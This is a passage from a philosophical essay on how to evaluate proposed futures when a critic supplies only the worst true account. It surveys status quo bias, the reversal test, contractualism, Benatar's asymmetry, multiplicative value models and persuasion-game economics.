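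Under Bernheim and Rangel's proposal, discarding a choice requires evidence that the person processed the information incorrectly. Disagreeing with the choice isn't enough. They also admit that some ambiguity may remain after all the suspect choices are discarded.

### The reversal test and its exceptions

The rules so far favour the present even when the evaluator has no bias towards it, and real evaluators may have that bias too. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and offer a way to detect it. People who think that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall should consider whether decreasing it would too. If they think it would, they need to explain why the present amount can't be improved on. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

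The reasoning is that a quantity can usually take many values, and only a few of them are local optima, where a small step in either direction makes things worse. It would be surprising if the present value happened to be one of them.

Bostrom and Ord apply the test mainly to human intelligence. Opponents of raising it predicted boredom, fiercer competition and greater inequality, but few of them would want to lower it. The test also applies to a 2004 report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The Council expressed many worries about longer lives, but said it wouldn't favour shorter ones and didn't consider the present lifespan ideal. It gave no reason to think both longer and shorter lives would be worse. The philosopher Michael Sandel, by contrast, may pass the test. He opposes genetic enhancement partly because it would increase parents' control over their children, and he seems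 to think parents already have too much control.

Suppose a proposed future has a 20-hour working week, and a critic describes people in it who have lost their sense of purpose. An evaluator could apply the test by asking whether a 60-hour week would be better than today's. If not, the critic would need to explain why the present week is about right.

The test is weakest for the kind of decision at issue here. It requires a quantity that can go up or down, and Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive when the change is very large, because a wide interval is more likely to contain an optimum. A whole new future changes thousands of things at once, many of them a great deal. The evaluator could apply the test to the length of the working week, but the entire proposal has no obvious opposite.

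Bostrom and Ord also accept that people can have good reasons to prefer the present value. One is that evolution may already have set it well. The average ratio of heart size to body size, for example, is probably close to the best one, since natural selection would have worked against worse ratios. This argument is weaker when the environment has changed, as it has for people with a sweet tooth now that sugar is cheap. It also fails when what helped our ancestors reproduce isn't what makes life go well. Institutions don't evolve in quite the same way, but people have repaired many of them over a long time, so a similar argument may apply.

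Transition costs are another good reason to keep things as they are. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior, yet it is unclear whether the United States should adopt it, because switching would be expensive. A world where everyone was four inches taller might be no worse than this one, but people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit. But transition costs usually occur once, while the benefits of a change can be permanent.

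Risk can also justify caution, if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Uncertainty alone doesn't favour the present, since a change may also turn out better than anyone imagined. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or science, which is another reason the good features of a future can be harder to convey than the bad ones.

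Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, suggest a further reason: somebody chose the default, and that choice may carry information. An employee who knows little about pensions might sensibly accept the default contribution, if the people who designed the form based it on what most employees choose. But if everybody reasons this way, a poor default can last a long time.

Bostrom and Ord developed a double reversal test to find out whether reasons like these are strong enough. In their story, a chemical enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. People should surely use it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and everybody will become more intelligent than before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should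 then poison the water to prevent this.

Almost everybody would say no. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in the story, there is a strong case for raising it in a world where nobody ever poisoned the water, because the end state is the same. They think the judgement in the story already accounts for transition costs and risk, since the people in it would face those too.

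The story separates two meanings of "status quo": the present level of something, and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Normally these coincide, but once the chemical starts to disappear, people have to choose between them. The worst-account rule protects whatever happens without intervention, so in the story it would let intelligence rise without review. In a world without the chemical, the same rule would let the critic veto the same increase.

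The double reversal test isn't decisive either. Some of the reluctance to poison the water may come from a dislike of harming people, not from a belief that higher intelligence would be good. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that acting and allowing may differ morally, and they limit their conclusion to consequences. Some defences of existing things don't depend on consequences.

### Experiments on the pull of the present

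The best-known experiments on status quo bias measure a much weaker effect than the one the rules produce. For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly in the first year of a business degree. In one question, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose how to invest it. Some saw a neutral version with only new options. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the investments and that the cost of changing was insignificant. Across the questionnaires, the researchers varied which option was the status quo and whether students had two, three or four options.

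In 46 of the 66 comparisons, students chose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often when there was no status quo, and least often when a different option was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results this way: if a share *n* of people choose an option with no status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*n* choose it when another option is. For two equally popular options, the status quo therefore wins by about 59% to 41%.

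The same equations imply that being the status quo helps unpopular options most. An option that 10% of people would choose in the neutral version rises to about 25% when it is the status quo, while one that 90% would choose rises only to about 92%. By comparison, an evaluator using the comparative version would refuse a change even if it looked better than the present under 90% of the descriptions.

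Another question measured the size of the effect by asking students to act as a water commissioner and divide scarce water between a town and farmers, after reading how much the previous commissioner had given the town. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous amount was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. Their answers shifted towards the earlier decision but were not determined by it.

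The results were less clear when students chose their own status quo by making an earlier decision. They decided how many aircraft an airline should lease in one year, then decided again for the next year under different economic conditions. Two of the four versions of this task gave significant evidence of bias, one gave a weak result in the expected direction, and one pointed slightly the other way. All the questionnaires also used hypothetical choices and were unpaid.

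Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real decisions at Harvard, where employees could change their health plan every year. Among employees aged 42 to 51, about 23% of those who had recently enrolled chose the established Blue Cross plan, compared with 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980. The difference was similar in other age groups, and only about 3% of employees switched plans in a typical year. But some long-enrolled employees may have had good reason to stay, such as a doctor they didn't want to leave.

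Another study that Bostrom and Ord describe closely resembles the two-description example. Researchers asked California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% kept their less reliable service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Most people in both groups preferred what they already had, though customers may have adapted to their service, for instance by buying equipment that needed steady power.

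The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested how people choose between whole lives in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In 1974, Robert Nozick had asked readers whether they would plug into a machine that could give them any experiences they wanted. Most people say no, and philosophers often take this to show that people care about living in reality. De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along because of a mistake, and could now leave.

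When De Brigard told students nothing specific about their real lives, 46% said they would stay in the machine. When he told them that they were really rich artists in Monaco, 50% said they would stay, compared with 87% when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison. If people refuse Nozick's machine only because they want to live in reality, far more students should have chosen to leave.

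But the groups were small, and people who leave the machine lose everyone they seem to know, so staying may reflect attachment more than bias. Dan Weijers, another philosopher, objected in 2014 that De Brigard's scenarios introduced other distractions. He asked people to choose for a stranger in a scenario designed to have no status quo, and their answers split far more evenly than answers to Nozick's original question. This suggests the status quo influences people's answers, though choosing for a stranger changes more than the starting point.

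### Precaution against doing nothing

If an evaluator applied the absolute version to the present as well, every option might fail. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle, which tell governments to prevent possible harms even when the evidence is uncertain. He argues that such a principle is paralysing because action, regulation and inaction all carry serious risks, so it forbids all three. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but it delays drugs that would save lives. A ban on nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal.

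Sunstein thinks that people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They pay more attention to losses than to gains they never receive, and they focus on dangers that come to mind easily. Exempting the present makes the worst-account rule appear to recommend something in the same way, because nobody asks what would happen if the evaluator heard the worst account of doing nothing.

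Defenders of precaution have replied that Sunstein criticizes too crude a version of the principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable results from the other options. In those cases, they should choose the option with the best worst outcome. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes.

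Gardiner's conditions justify keeping the present in some cases, such as when people are already comfortable and a proposed future might contain the hidden horrors of a siren world. They don't justify exempting the present in every case. If the present has an unacceptable worst outcome, keeping it doesn't guarantee a tolerable minimum, and people who are hungry or in danger care a great deal about gains.

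The philosopher Daniel Steel replies differently in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Under his consistency requirement, a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. If a version forbids every option, he would adjust how much harm it takes to trigger the principle. In the invented example, a rule against any society with murders forbids both the present and the safer future. A rule against societies with more than 100,000 murders a year forbids only the present, so precaution would favour the change. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and a limit of 5,000 would forbid both societies again.

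## The case for letting the condemnation stand

An evaluator who knows both murder rates in the invented example and still rejects the safer future isn't obviously mistaken. The critic may have found a fact that justifies rejecting that future despite its lower murder rate. Novelists, philosophers and economists have given several reasons to think such a fact can exist, but they disagree about what kind of fact it would be.

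### One victim

The most famous refusal is Ivan Karamazov's, in *Rebellion*, a chapter of Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan behaves much like a critic. He tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, that he likes to collect "certain facts" from newspapers and books, mostly about cruelty to children. Parents shut a girl of five in a freezing outhouse all night. A general sets his hounds on a boy of eight who lamed one of them with a stone. Dostoevsky told his editor that the stories about children were real. Ivan admits that he deliberately leaves out adults because his point is clearest with children.

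Ivan grants the best possible account of the future, an eternal harmony in which everyone finally understands what the suffering was for. He even thinks he might join in the praise if he lived to see it. He refuses in advance anyway, because the harmony isn't worth the tears of one tortured child, and he respectfully returns his entrance ticket to God. Unlike the trick with the cardiologists, his argument doesn't generalise from its examples. An advocate couldn't change his mind by supplying the size of the population, since he has already conceded everything an advocate could say. Ivan then asks whether Alyosha would agree to design a world that made everybody happy in the end if it required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says he wouldn't.

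William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), imagined millions of people kept permanently happy on condition that one "lost soul" far away led a life of lonely torture. He thought we might be tempted, but would immediately feel how hideous it would be to enjoy happiness accepted on those terms. Ursula K. Le Guin turned James's idea into a story, *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), in which a city's happiness depends on one child who lives in filth in a locked basement room. The citizens usually learn about the child between the ages of eight and twelve. Most of them come to accept it, but a few walk out of the city and don't return.

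In all three cases, the author stipulates that the happiness depends on the suffering. The murders in the invented example make nobody else's life better, so they are a reason to improve the future further rather than something its other inhabitants' happiness depends on. An evaluator can often distinguish the two kinds of harm by asking what would happen to everybody else if the harm stopped. Some harms lie in between, such as the deaths that a road network causes. Nobody wants them, but nobody knows how to have the roads without any deaths.

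Refusing also does nothing for the victim. The child stays in the basement when people walk away from Omelas, and the children Ivan describes have already suffered. Refusing makes sense as a way to avoid taking part in something terrible, but it makes less sense as a choice between two worlds if children are tortured in both.

James gives a further reply in the same address, where he uses the lost soul only to show that our moral feelings don't all come from associating things with pleasure and pain. Later he writes that "there are no absolute evils" and that the real choice is always between two total universes. His own principle is to satisfy as many demands as possible, but he doesn't explain how to weigh the lost soul's demand against those of millions. If it counts as one among many, his principle seems to recommend the bargain he found hideous.

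### Complaints and the alternatives to them

Contractualism, a theory of what people owe each other, offers a more systematic reason why one person's objection might be decisive. In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any system of rules "which no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. He asks what people could reject rather than what they could accept because an unusually self-sacrificing person might reasonably accept a terrible burden for the good of others. That wouldn't make it unreasonable for someone else to refuse it.

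Contractualists of this kind compare complaints one person at a time and don't add them up. A million people with mild headaches don't together have a stronger complaint than one person who will die. On their view, the critic's story about a victim may contain a complaint, and pointing to the number of happy people elsewhere doesn't answer it.

In a large population, somebody always has a terrible complaint. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualism then faces a dilemma about what people know when they judge a rule. Suppose a city is considering a bridge that will save thousands of people a few minutes a day, but one worker will die building it. If people judge the rule knowing how things will turn out for them (the *ex post* view), the worker's complaint is far stronger than any driver's, and the city can't build the bridge. Nearly every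 useful activity puts somebody at risk of serious harm, so Fried concludes that the theory would rule out all action.

On the *ex ante* view, in which people know only their chances, even the worker may favour a rule that permits bridges. But according to Fried, people in that position will mostly choose the rules with the greatest total benefit. Contractualists developed their theory largely to avoid judging rules by such totals.

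Frick (2015) defends an *ex ante* version of contractualism in *Contractualism and social risk*. A vaccine that occasionally kills a child may be justifiable to every child beforehand if it lowers each one's overall risk of dying. To stop this reasoning from permitting too much, Frick adds that every action in a procedure must be justifiable when somebody performs it. If Omelas chose its child by lot, every citizen might have excellent odds before the draw, but whoever locked the basement door afterwards couldn't justify it to the child inside. In the invented example, the people who approve the future take no such step in the murders.

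The *ex ante* view has its own problems. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated, since the risk was fair to them when they faced it. If victims do have such a claim, an evaluator could approve a future and still owe something to the people it harms. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that contractualists should give priority to standpoints that definitely belong to actual people over those that may belong to nobody. This priority could matter a great deal for a distant future, because most of its inhabitants will never exist if the evaluator rejects it.

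Scanlon's theory includes a reply to the problem of large populations. He wrote in 1982 that it would be unreasonable to reject a rule because it burdens you when every alternative would burden others much more. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls such justification "interactive", since the strength of one person's reasons depends on the reasons of people in other positions. In the invented example, murder victims in the proposed future and in the present both have very strong complaints, so neither complaint alone can decide between the two societies. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) allows numbers to break such ties, which would favour the safer future. The *ex ante* view would also favour it, since each person would prefer a yearly risk of one in a million to one in ten thousand.

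Scanlon contrasts his approach with that of the philosopher Gerald Gaus. Gaus holds that a moral principle is justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no principle in that area. On this view, one person who thinks the poor deserve no help could block a duty to help them. Scanlon asks what has become of respect for the people whose need goes unmet. The worst-account rule resembles Gaus's requirement more than Scanlon's, because an objection to the proposed future succeeds without being compared with the objections to doing nothing.

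Scanlon also requires that the agreement be informed, to exclude agreement based on false beliefs about consequences. A rejection based on such beliefs would presumably not count either.

### If coming into existence is always a harm

The philosopher David Benatar condemns every future that contains new sentient life, however few victims it has. He bases his argument, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure.

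| | If a person exists | If the person never exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

The right-hand column is controversial. Benatar claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing is therefore better with respect to pain and no worse with respect to pleasure, so coming into existence is always a harm, even for somebody whose life is perfect apart from one pinprick, though that harm would be tiny.

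Benatar accepts the asymmetry mainly because it explains some common judgements. Many people think it would be wrong to have a child who would suffer terribly, but not that anybody has a duty to have a child who would be happy. We feel sad for people suffering in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Benatar also argues separately that most lives are worse than the people living them think. Psychologists have found that people tend to remember good things more readily than bad ones, expect too much of the future, and get used to hardship. People also judge their lives by comparison with others', so they overlook troubles that everyone has, such as tiredness and hunger. If he is right, an evaluator shouldn't be reassured by an advocate's truthful report that nearly everybody in a future is satisfied with life.

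A critic who wanted to persuade Benatar wouldn't need to select anything, because a perfectly representative description of any future with births in it would do. The same is true of the present. (Benatar doesn't conclude that people now alive should die. He distinguishes a life worth continuing from a life worth starting.)

One objection to the asymmetry is that if the absence of pain can be good without being good *for* anybody, it is unclear why the absence of pleasure can't be bad without being bad for anybody. The common judgements don't settle this, since they have other explanations. For instance, people may think that duties not to cause harm are stronger than duties to create benefits. The psychological evidence suggests that people overrate their lives, but it doesn't show by how much, so most lives could still be well worth living. Getting used to a hardship may also make a life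 better, rather than hide how bad it is.

Some views that do count happiness in favour of existence reach a similar conclusion. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* points out that if there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, even a small risk of the worst futures can make extinction preferable. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −1,000, a 0.2% chance of the worst outweighs a 99.8% chance of the best. The summary treats this as a reason to doubt such views.

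### One flaw among many factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, give a different reason to take a single damning fact seriously. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion happy people live more or less as they like, without war and with very little animal suffering. They argue that even this society could lose most of its potential value through flaws its inhabitants don't notice. It might treat digital minds as property, as people treat software today. But giving those minds full voting rights might be no safer, because they could soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Settling other star systems would be a catastrophe on some environmentalist views, while leaving them empty would be an enormous waste on other views. Often no option is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

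Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others scores about 0.034, while one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more.

The example below, with three factors and invented scores, shows how the critic could use this. A perfect society would score 1 on each factor.

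| Society | Human wellbeing | Freedom | Treatment of non-human minds | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.040 |
| Future A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.081 |
| Future B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.032 |
| Future A with the flaw repaired | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.729 |

A critic could truthfully say that Future A loses more than 90% of its potential value because of one flaw. The evaluator should take this seriously, since repairing the flaw would make A nine times as valuable. But the present loses 96%, so an evaluator who refuses A and keeps the present gives up half of A's value. Future B, whose flaw is only slightly worse, is worse than the present despite a much higher average score. An evaluator has reason to prefer the present to a future that is worse than it, but not to one that merely falls far short of the best possible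 future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill write that a moral view can find a catastrophic loss of potential value in today's world without implying that things have got worse or that extinction would be better. Similarly, a reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model's factors, which lie between 0 and 1, leave out futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors wouldn't easily fix this, because two negatives multiply to a positive, so two terrible flaws would together count as something good.

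The percentages also raise a problem, because Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by gambles. If Future A has 8% of the value of the best future, a guarantee of A is about as good as an 8% chance of the best future and a 92% chance of extinction. Most people would surely choose the guarantee. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* concedes that intuition strongly favours a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future, but holds that the intuition is mistaken. Anyone who trusts the intuition has a reason to doubt that one flaw can remove so much value.

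Some views are even more sensitive. Suppose there is a limit to how much good things can add to the value of a future, and a separate limit to how much bad things can subtract. A vast civilisation could easily reach the first limit, after which more good things would add almost nothing. But even a tiny share of it can contain a great many bad things. In one natural model, the future loses at least half of its potential value if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes towards bad things. A critic who found that one part would have found something important, even though no representative sample would show it.

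None of this means that very good futures are unlikely. Forethought's companion essay *Convergence and Compromise* notes that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for those arrangements. A critic who finds flaws one at a time could help people aim for such futures, if the evaluator sends each proposal back for repair instead of rejecting it permanently.

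### Refusing and waiting

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argues for keeping existing things even when something better could replace them. He holds that valuing something partly means wanting that particular thing to survive, not just wanting as much value in the world as possible. Suppose a town could demolish a fine old library and build a slightly better one on the site. Someone who cared only about the total amount of value would do so, but Cohen would keep the old library. He allows that a large enough improvement could justify the loss.

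On Cohen's view, the loss of the languages, places and customs in a critic's account can therefore justify refusal, not just nostalgia. Delay wouldn't help, since the library is just as lost if the town demolishes it in ten years. Jacob Nebel, another philosopher, argued in 2015 that such conservatism may make some status quo bias rational. This conservatism also offers a possible answer to the reversal test, because losing something valuable can be worse than never having had something equally valuable.

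But Cohen argues only for conserving what is valuable. He was a lifelong socialist and had no wish to conserve injustice. His argument gives no reason to refuse a future that keeps the library and ends hunger, and the more a change removes the bad and keeps the good, the less his argument counts against it.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, describes a reason to wait. If a development would permanently destroy a natural area, and people will later learn more about the development's costs and benefits, preserving the area for now has extra value because it keeps both options open.

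For example, suppose a change has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points in each of the next two decades and a 40% chance of losing 10 in each. Changing nothing scores zero. If people adopt the change now and can't reverse it, they should expect to gain 2 points per decade, or 4 in total. If they wait, and learn during the first decade which way it would go, they can adopt it only if it is good. Waiting is better because it gives them a 60% chance of gaining 10 points in the second decade, an expected gain of 6.

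The result assumes that people would learn something by waiting and that they could not reverse the change. If people would learn nothing by waiting, they should expect to gain only 2 points from adopting the change in the second decade, so they should adopt it immediately. If they could reverse the change after seeing how it went, they should also adopt it immediately, with an expected gain of 8. Even when both assumptions hold, they should adopt it immediately if its chance of being good is above two-thirds.

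Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports delay rather than a permanent veto, and refusal only if what people learn turns out to be bad. Under the worst-account rule, further research on the safer future wouldn't help, because that future would still contain 10,000 murders a year for the critic to describe. Delay also does irreversible harm, since each year of waiting for the safer future would mean about 790,000 additional deaths. Waiting makes most sense when people expect to learn something that could change their decision, such as whether a proposal is a siren world.

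James recommended something between refusing and waiting. He thought philosophers should begin with a presumption in favour of existing customs, which have survived a very long experiment in living together. But he regarded no custom as final. Anyone could try to replace one, at some personal risk, and the attempt should be judged by how much more outcry or contentment followed. A small, reversible trial would provide that kind of evidence, which no description of a future can.

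### The present by the same standards

Most of these arguments apply to the present as well as the future. Ivan's stories come from the Russia and Europe he lives in, and his complaint is about a world that already exists. Scanlon admits that weighing complaints against each other tends to produce extremely demanding duties, because people in desperate need have much stronger complaints than people who would have to give something up to help them. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, who considers such demands an appropriate response to the current state of the world. Benatar's argument applies to every birth this year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering of farmed animals alone may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries.

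Cohen does favour what already exists, but only the valuable parts of it. Arrow and Fisher favour keeping options open, which differs from favouring the present because doing nothing can also close options.

None of these views depends on the evaluator mistaking a few bad examples for a typical sample. People who hold one of them could learn everything about a future and still object to it, so they don't need a rule that lets the critic's account decide by itself.

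They differ in what an evaluator could do if the present were judged by the same standard. Scanlon could look for the arrangement whose strongest complaint is weakest. Moorhouse and MacAskill could compare products, and even Benatar could prefer a future with fewer births and less pain. But an evaluator who rejects any world that contains a tortured child would have to reject the present along with every likely alternative, leaving nothing to choose. Ivan sees this difficulty himself. When Alyosha calls his position rebellion, he replies, "One can hardly live in rebellion, and I want to live."

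## The case that a full hearing saves good futures

Ivan Karamazov refuses the eternal harmony after granting everything an advocate could say for it. But an evaluator who rejects the safer future after a day of hearing about its murders has not yet heard how many people live there or how many murders happen now. On the view that a full hearing saves good futures, the evaluator's case is the normal one. This view holds that damning descriptions persuade people who have heard too little or have forgotten what the critic's job is, and that the remedy is to let the advocate reply.

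### What true statements suggest

So far, a description has counted as accurate if every statement in it is true. One way to defend good futures is to set a stricter standard for accuracy.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people convey more than they say. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the conversation needs and staying relevant. They then work out what the speaker must believe for the remark to make sense. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more than that, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature.

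Suppose the critic says of the safer future that "thousands of people are murdered there every year". This is true, since 10,000 are. But the evaluator is choosing between that future and the present, so the remark seems relevant only if murder is common there, or at least more common than it is now. Both suggestions are false, because the murder rate there is one in a million and today's is a hundred times higher. A long list of horrors similarly suggests that the horrors are typical.

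Paltering is misleading someone with true statements, as opposed to keeping quiet. A seller who doesn't mention a car's bad gearbox is keeping quiet, but one who answers a question about the gearbox by saying that the car started first time all winter is paltering.

A stricter standard would require what a description suggests to be true, as well as what it states. The critic could still tell every murder story, but would have to withdraw the false suggestion about the murder rate. Grice pointed out that speakers can easily do this, and here the critic could say that "thousands of people are murdered there every year, though far fewer than today". The murders would still count against the future, but an evaluator who rejected it would not be doing so because of a mistake about how common murder is there.

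The usual reply is that no description is free of suggestion. "Ten thousand people are murdered there every year" makes murder sound common. "Your chance of being murdered in any year is one in a million" makes the risk sound negligible. "Murder is 99% rarer than it is today" makes the whole society sound like an improvement, which it may not be. All three statements are true, but combining them doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the comparison. An advocate would compare the future with the present, while a critic would compare it with a village that has had no murders in living memory. Anyone enforcing the stricter standard would also have to know what each listener would conclude. Evans and colleagues had a similar worry about vagueness when they proposed enforcing only narrow truthfulness.

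The reply is right about description in general, but it doesn't help the critic here. "Murder is more common there than here" is a definite claim with a known answer, so the evaluator can ask the critic whether it is true without needing a theory of every possible suggestion.

Implicatures also depend on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. If readers knew that the teacher's university forbade comments on a student's philosophy, they would conclude nothing from the teacher's silence about it. Likewise, an evaluator who remembers that the critic's task is to give the worst true account has no reason to treat the list as a fair sample. Economists have worked out how much such an evaluator could learn from the critic alone.

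### What the critic's silence reveals

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory of persuasion games, in which sellers try to influence buyers with information that buyers can verify. The theory's central result goes back to two 1981 papers, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

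Suppose each seller of a used car knows its value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Sellers can prove the value at no cost or say nothing, but they can't lie, and buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth. If every seller said nothing, buyers would pay 50. Anyone with a car worth more than 50 would then do better to prove it. Buyers would realise that the silent sellers have cars worth between 0 and 50, and would offer them 25, so everyone with a car worth more than 25 would speak up too. The offer to silent sellers would keep halving until only the worst car was left, a process economists call unravelling.

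Vague claims unravel as well. If a seller proves only that a car is worth "at least 60", buyers should assume it is worth exactly 60, because a seller with a car worth 70 would have proved 70. Buyers only need to assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has proved, which requires no knowledge of cars.

With a critic, by contrast, the evaluator should assume the best about whatever the critic leaves out, because the critic wants the future to look bad. Suppose a critic tells 10,000 murder stories but doesn't mention the murder rate. If the rate were higher than today's, the critic would have said so, and the evaluator can therefore conclude that it isn't, even without hearing from the advocate. If murder is the worst thing the critic lists, the evaluator can also conclude that nothing worse happens in that future.

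The earlier model shows roughly how much a sceptical evaluator could learn. With 10,000 features on a bell curve, the worst five average about 3.5 points below the mean. An evaluator who hears that they average −2.5 adds 3.5 and correctly concludes that the mean is about 1. This estimate will usually be within 0.3 of the truth. Naming milder features wouldn't help the critic, because the evaluator would then think even better of the future.

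That estimate depends on knowing the number of features and the shape of the curve. If the values followed the double exponential distribution, the same five values would imply a mean of about 3. Unravelling in general also relies on demanding assumptions. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) treat the question of why sellers don't voluntarily disclose everything as one of the field's main theoretical issues.

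The evaluator must be confident that the critic has the facts. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers don't know the quality of their goods, sellers with bad goods can stay silent and pass for sellers who don't know. A critic of a complex future can't have looked everywhere, so silence about slavery might mean that there is none or that the critic hasn't found it.

For a full hearing to work, facts must also be easy to prove. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing facts is burdensome, each speaker may disclose less because others are disclosing more, and an additional speaker can leave the listener worse off. Adding an advocate could therefore make the critic less thorough.

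Another condition is that the evaluator knows what the critic might have said. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the example of a patient who doesn't know which factors matter in choosing a treatment, and so relies on a doctor who may profit from one of the options. An evaluator who has never wondered whether software can suffer won't notice if the critic leaves that question out.

People must also agree on which facts are bad news. Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, a firm may keep quiet about quality even if disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad. If a committee must approve a future in which religion is central to public life, a critic might leave religion out because half the members would be delighted by it. The committee then can't infer much from the critic's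 silence about whether the future is good.

Finally, a seller profits from every increase in the buyer's estimate, whereas a critic who wants a future rejected gains nothing by making the evaluator dislike it more than rejection requires. *Selected Facts* studies a sender who wants a proposal accepted, and who must choose facts that fit both the cases where the receiver would agree with her and the cases where the receiver wouldn't. A critic can do the same in reverse. Suppose the critic reports the same murders and the same dying languages in ten futures, six of them bad and four good. Hearing only this, the evaluator rightly thinks each one is probably bad, and rejects all ten. In the six bad futures the critic could have proved something worse, but had no need to. So a critic can get four good futures rejected even though the evaluator is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the critic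 is doing. If the evaluator instead gave a mark out of 10 and the critic wanted it as low as possible, critics of the bad futures would have a reason to say more, and their silence would become informative again.

### When each side can correct the other

The case for a full hearing would be stronger if the evaluator didn't have to be so sophisticated. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

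A naive evaluator believes whatever anybody proves and never wonders what they have left out. If this evaluator is about to reject a future that they would approve if they knew everything, the advocate can win approval by laying out all the facts. The critic can likewise use the full facts to stop the evaluator from approving a future that they would reject if fully informed. One side always gains by correcting the mistake, so it will be corrected as long as both sides can keep talking. In the running example, the advocate only has to supply two population figures and the current number of murders, 800,000 a year.

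Milgrom and Roberts also warn that when the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is "not generally sufficient". Two opposing parties may both want something other than what is best for the evaluator. Suppose that, with full knowledge, the evaluator would rate the present 5 out of 10, Future A 6 and Future B 9. The critic wants to keep the present and the advocate wants A. Neither wants B, so neither mentions it, and the evaluator settles for A. Future B might be A with its worst flaw repaired. A contest over a single proposal can produce the right verdict on that proposal and still miss a much better option.

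Vaccari (2023) restates two further conditions, that the parties are well informed and that misreporting has consequences severe enough to deter it. An enforceable ban on false statements would meet the second condition, but the first is harder to meet because the future being described doesn't exist yet.

### What happens when time runs out

The naive evaluator is safe only because somebody can always lay out all the facts. For a rich future, nobody has the time.

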